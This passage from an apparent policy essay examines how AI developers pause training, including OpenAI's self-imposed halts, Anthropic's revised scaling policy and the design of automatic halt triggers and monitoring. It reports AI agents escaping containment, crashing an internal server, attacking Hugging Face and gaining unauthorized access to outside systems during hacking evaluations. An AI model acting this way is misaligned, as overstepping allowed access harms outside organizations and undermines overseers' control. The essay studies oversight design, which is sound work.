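The two broadest pauses were thus discretionary, which suggests that people in charge will sometimes choose to do something costly. OpenAI said that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". But both pauses came after the company's agents had already got out, and management imposed them on itself, so they are weak evidence of what an overseer could impose.

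OpenAI has since turned some of this improvisation into rules. Training now runs offline, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Once someone orders a halt, the model's output must end within 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company was still writing the framework for this in late September.

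OpenAI has also asked for rules that it could not rewrite alone. In August it urged California to require monitoring of models during training and testing, a year after lobbying against SB 53. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said smaller developers would likely find the requirements harder to afford, which would protect OpenAI from competition, but he thought the protections might still be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

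### Anthropic gives up pausing alone

Anthropic had the best-known commitment of this kind. From 2023, its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, said the company would pause training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to make them safe. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause regardless of what other developers did. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public reports on risk. The company would still consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

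Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it would help nobody if the company stopped training while competitors went ahead. Anthropic also argued that a single company could not meet the strictest security requirements without help from governments and the rest of the industry, and that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. The experience with Astra suggests that Anthropic was right that it is hard to measure whether a trigger has been met.

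Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found the change understandable but worrying. He feared that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. A promise to pause is also most useful when a developer has a lot to lose by pausing, so dropping it as competition intensifies removes it when it is most needed.

The new condition is also weak because only one developer can be in the lead. If every company adopted the same policy, at most one would have to consider a delay, and none would if each believed that another was ahead. An agreement that they all stop at the same threshold would avoid this, but someone would have to verify that they had stopped.

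Under the policy's earlier terms, Anthropic's board had to approve changes in consultation with the LTBT. The company's overseers had a say in whether to keep an automatic trigger, so even an automatic trigger depended on their willingness to resist management. OpenAI's framework allows a milder change. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards, but it must say so publicly, keep them stricter than the rival's, and find that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk.

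By August, OpenAI and Anthropic had swapped their usual roles. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its commitment to safety had not changed and its guardrails prevented the behavior that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report and said a pause was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held. Anthropic itself now judges whether they are holding. Not For Private Gain notes that Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, after someone accidentally left them outside a sealed test environment, though it considers OpenAI's incident more serious.

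### When there is no time to escalate

The case for strict triggers is strongest where a first failure could leave no chance to respond, because an enforcement pyramid works only if the regulator is still there to take the next step. OpenAI's framework tracks only dangers whose harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable", so by its own description these risks leave little room for warnings and second chances.

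Suppose a model in use has a 1% chance each week of causing an irreversible harm of 10,000 units, and halting it causes a loss of 30 units. An overseer that spends one week asking for a correction and another ordering it before halting the model allows an expected harm of about 200 units. Even if the two earlier steps always fixed the problem at the end of the second week and did no harm themselves, they would be better than halting at once only if the weekly chance of that harm were below about 0.15%.

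Letting an overseer choose among mild measures can also lead to endless bargaining. Schelling observed that a ban on all poison gas in war is easier to keep than a limit on how much armies may use, because "none" needs no further definition. Once an overseer lets a model go ahead with some restrictions, the developer can always propose slightly fewer. OpenAI's framework already leans this way, since under it safety staff are to recommend steps "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. In August, a rule that required a "halt" led to a pause of some activities, which may have been sensible but makes a firm rule negotiable.

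Defenders of graduated tools can reply that an overseer doesn't have to start with the mildest one. Within days, OpenAI went from stopping one run to stopping nearly all work on its best models. The overseer can also suspend the model before discussing the remedy, so that escalation takes time but exposes nobody to the fault. During training, this works only if the overseer has authority over training.

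Small steps bring problems to light while they are still small. Before the attack on Hugging Face, staff let the hacking test continue despite the suspicious activity in June. On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. The company repaired it and resumed its hacking evaluations three days later. Neither event looked serious enough to justify halting a whole program, so a rule that could only halt the program would probably have had a trigger set too high to catch them. A rule that suspended a test after any unexplained breach, until someone outside the team had explained it, could have applied both times.

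Such a rule would be a lower rung on a ladder of automatic responses, much like the early categories in banking. It would stop many harmless tests, but each stop would be short and easy to reverse. It would also depend on monitoring being switched on, and OpenAI's monitors of its models' reasoning did not run on the evaluations that led to the attack. The company estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the activity being monitored. For dangers that nobody could undo, the first response could be a halt that lasts until an overseer outside the company agrees to lift it. The developer would then have to persuade the overseer to let it continue, and a hesitant overseer could keep the model stopped by doing nothing.
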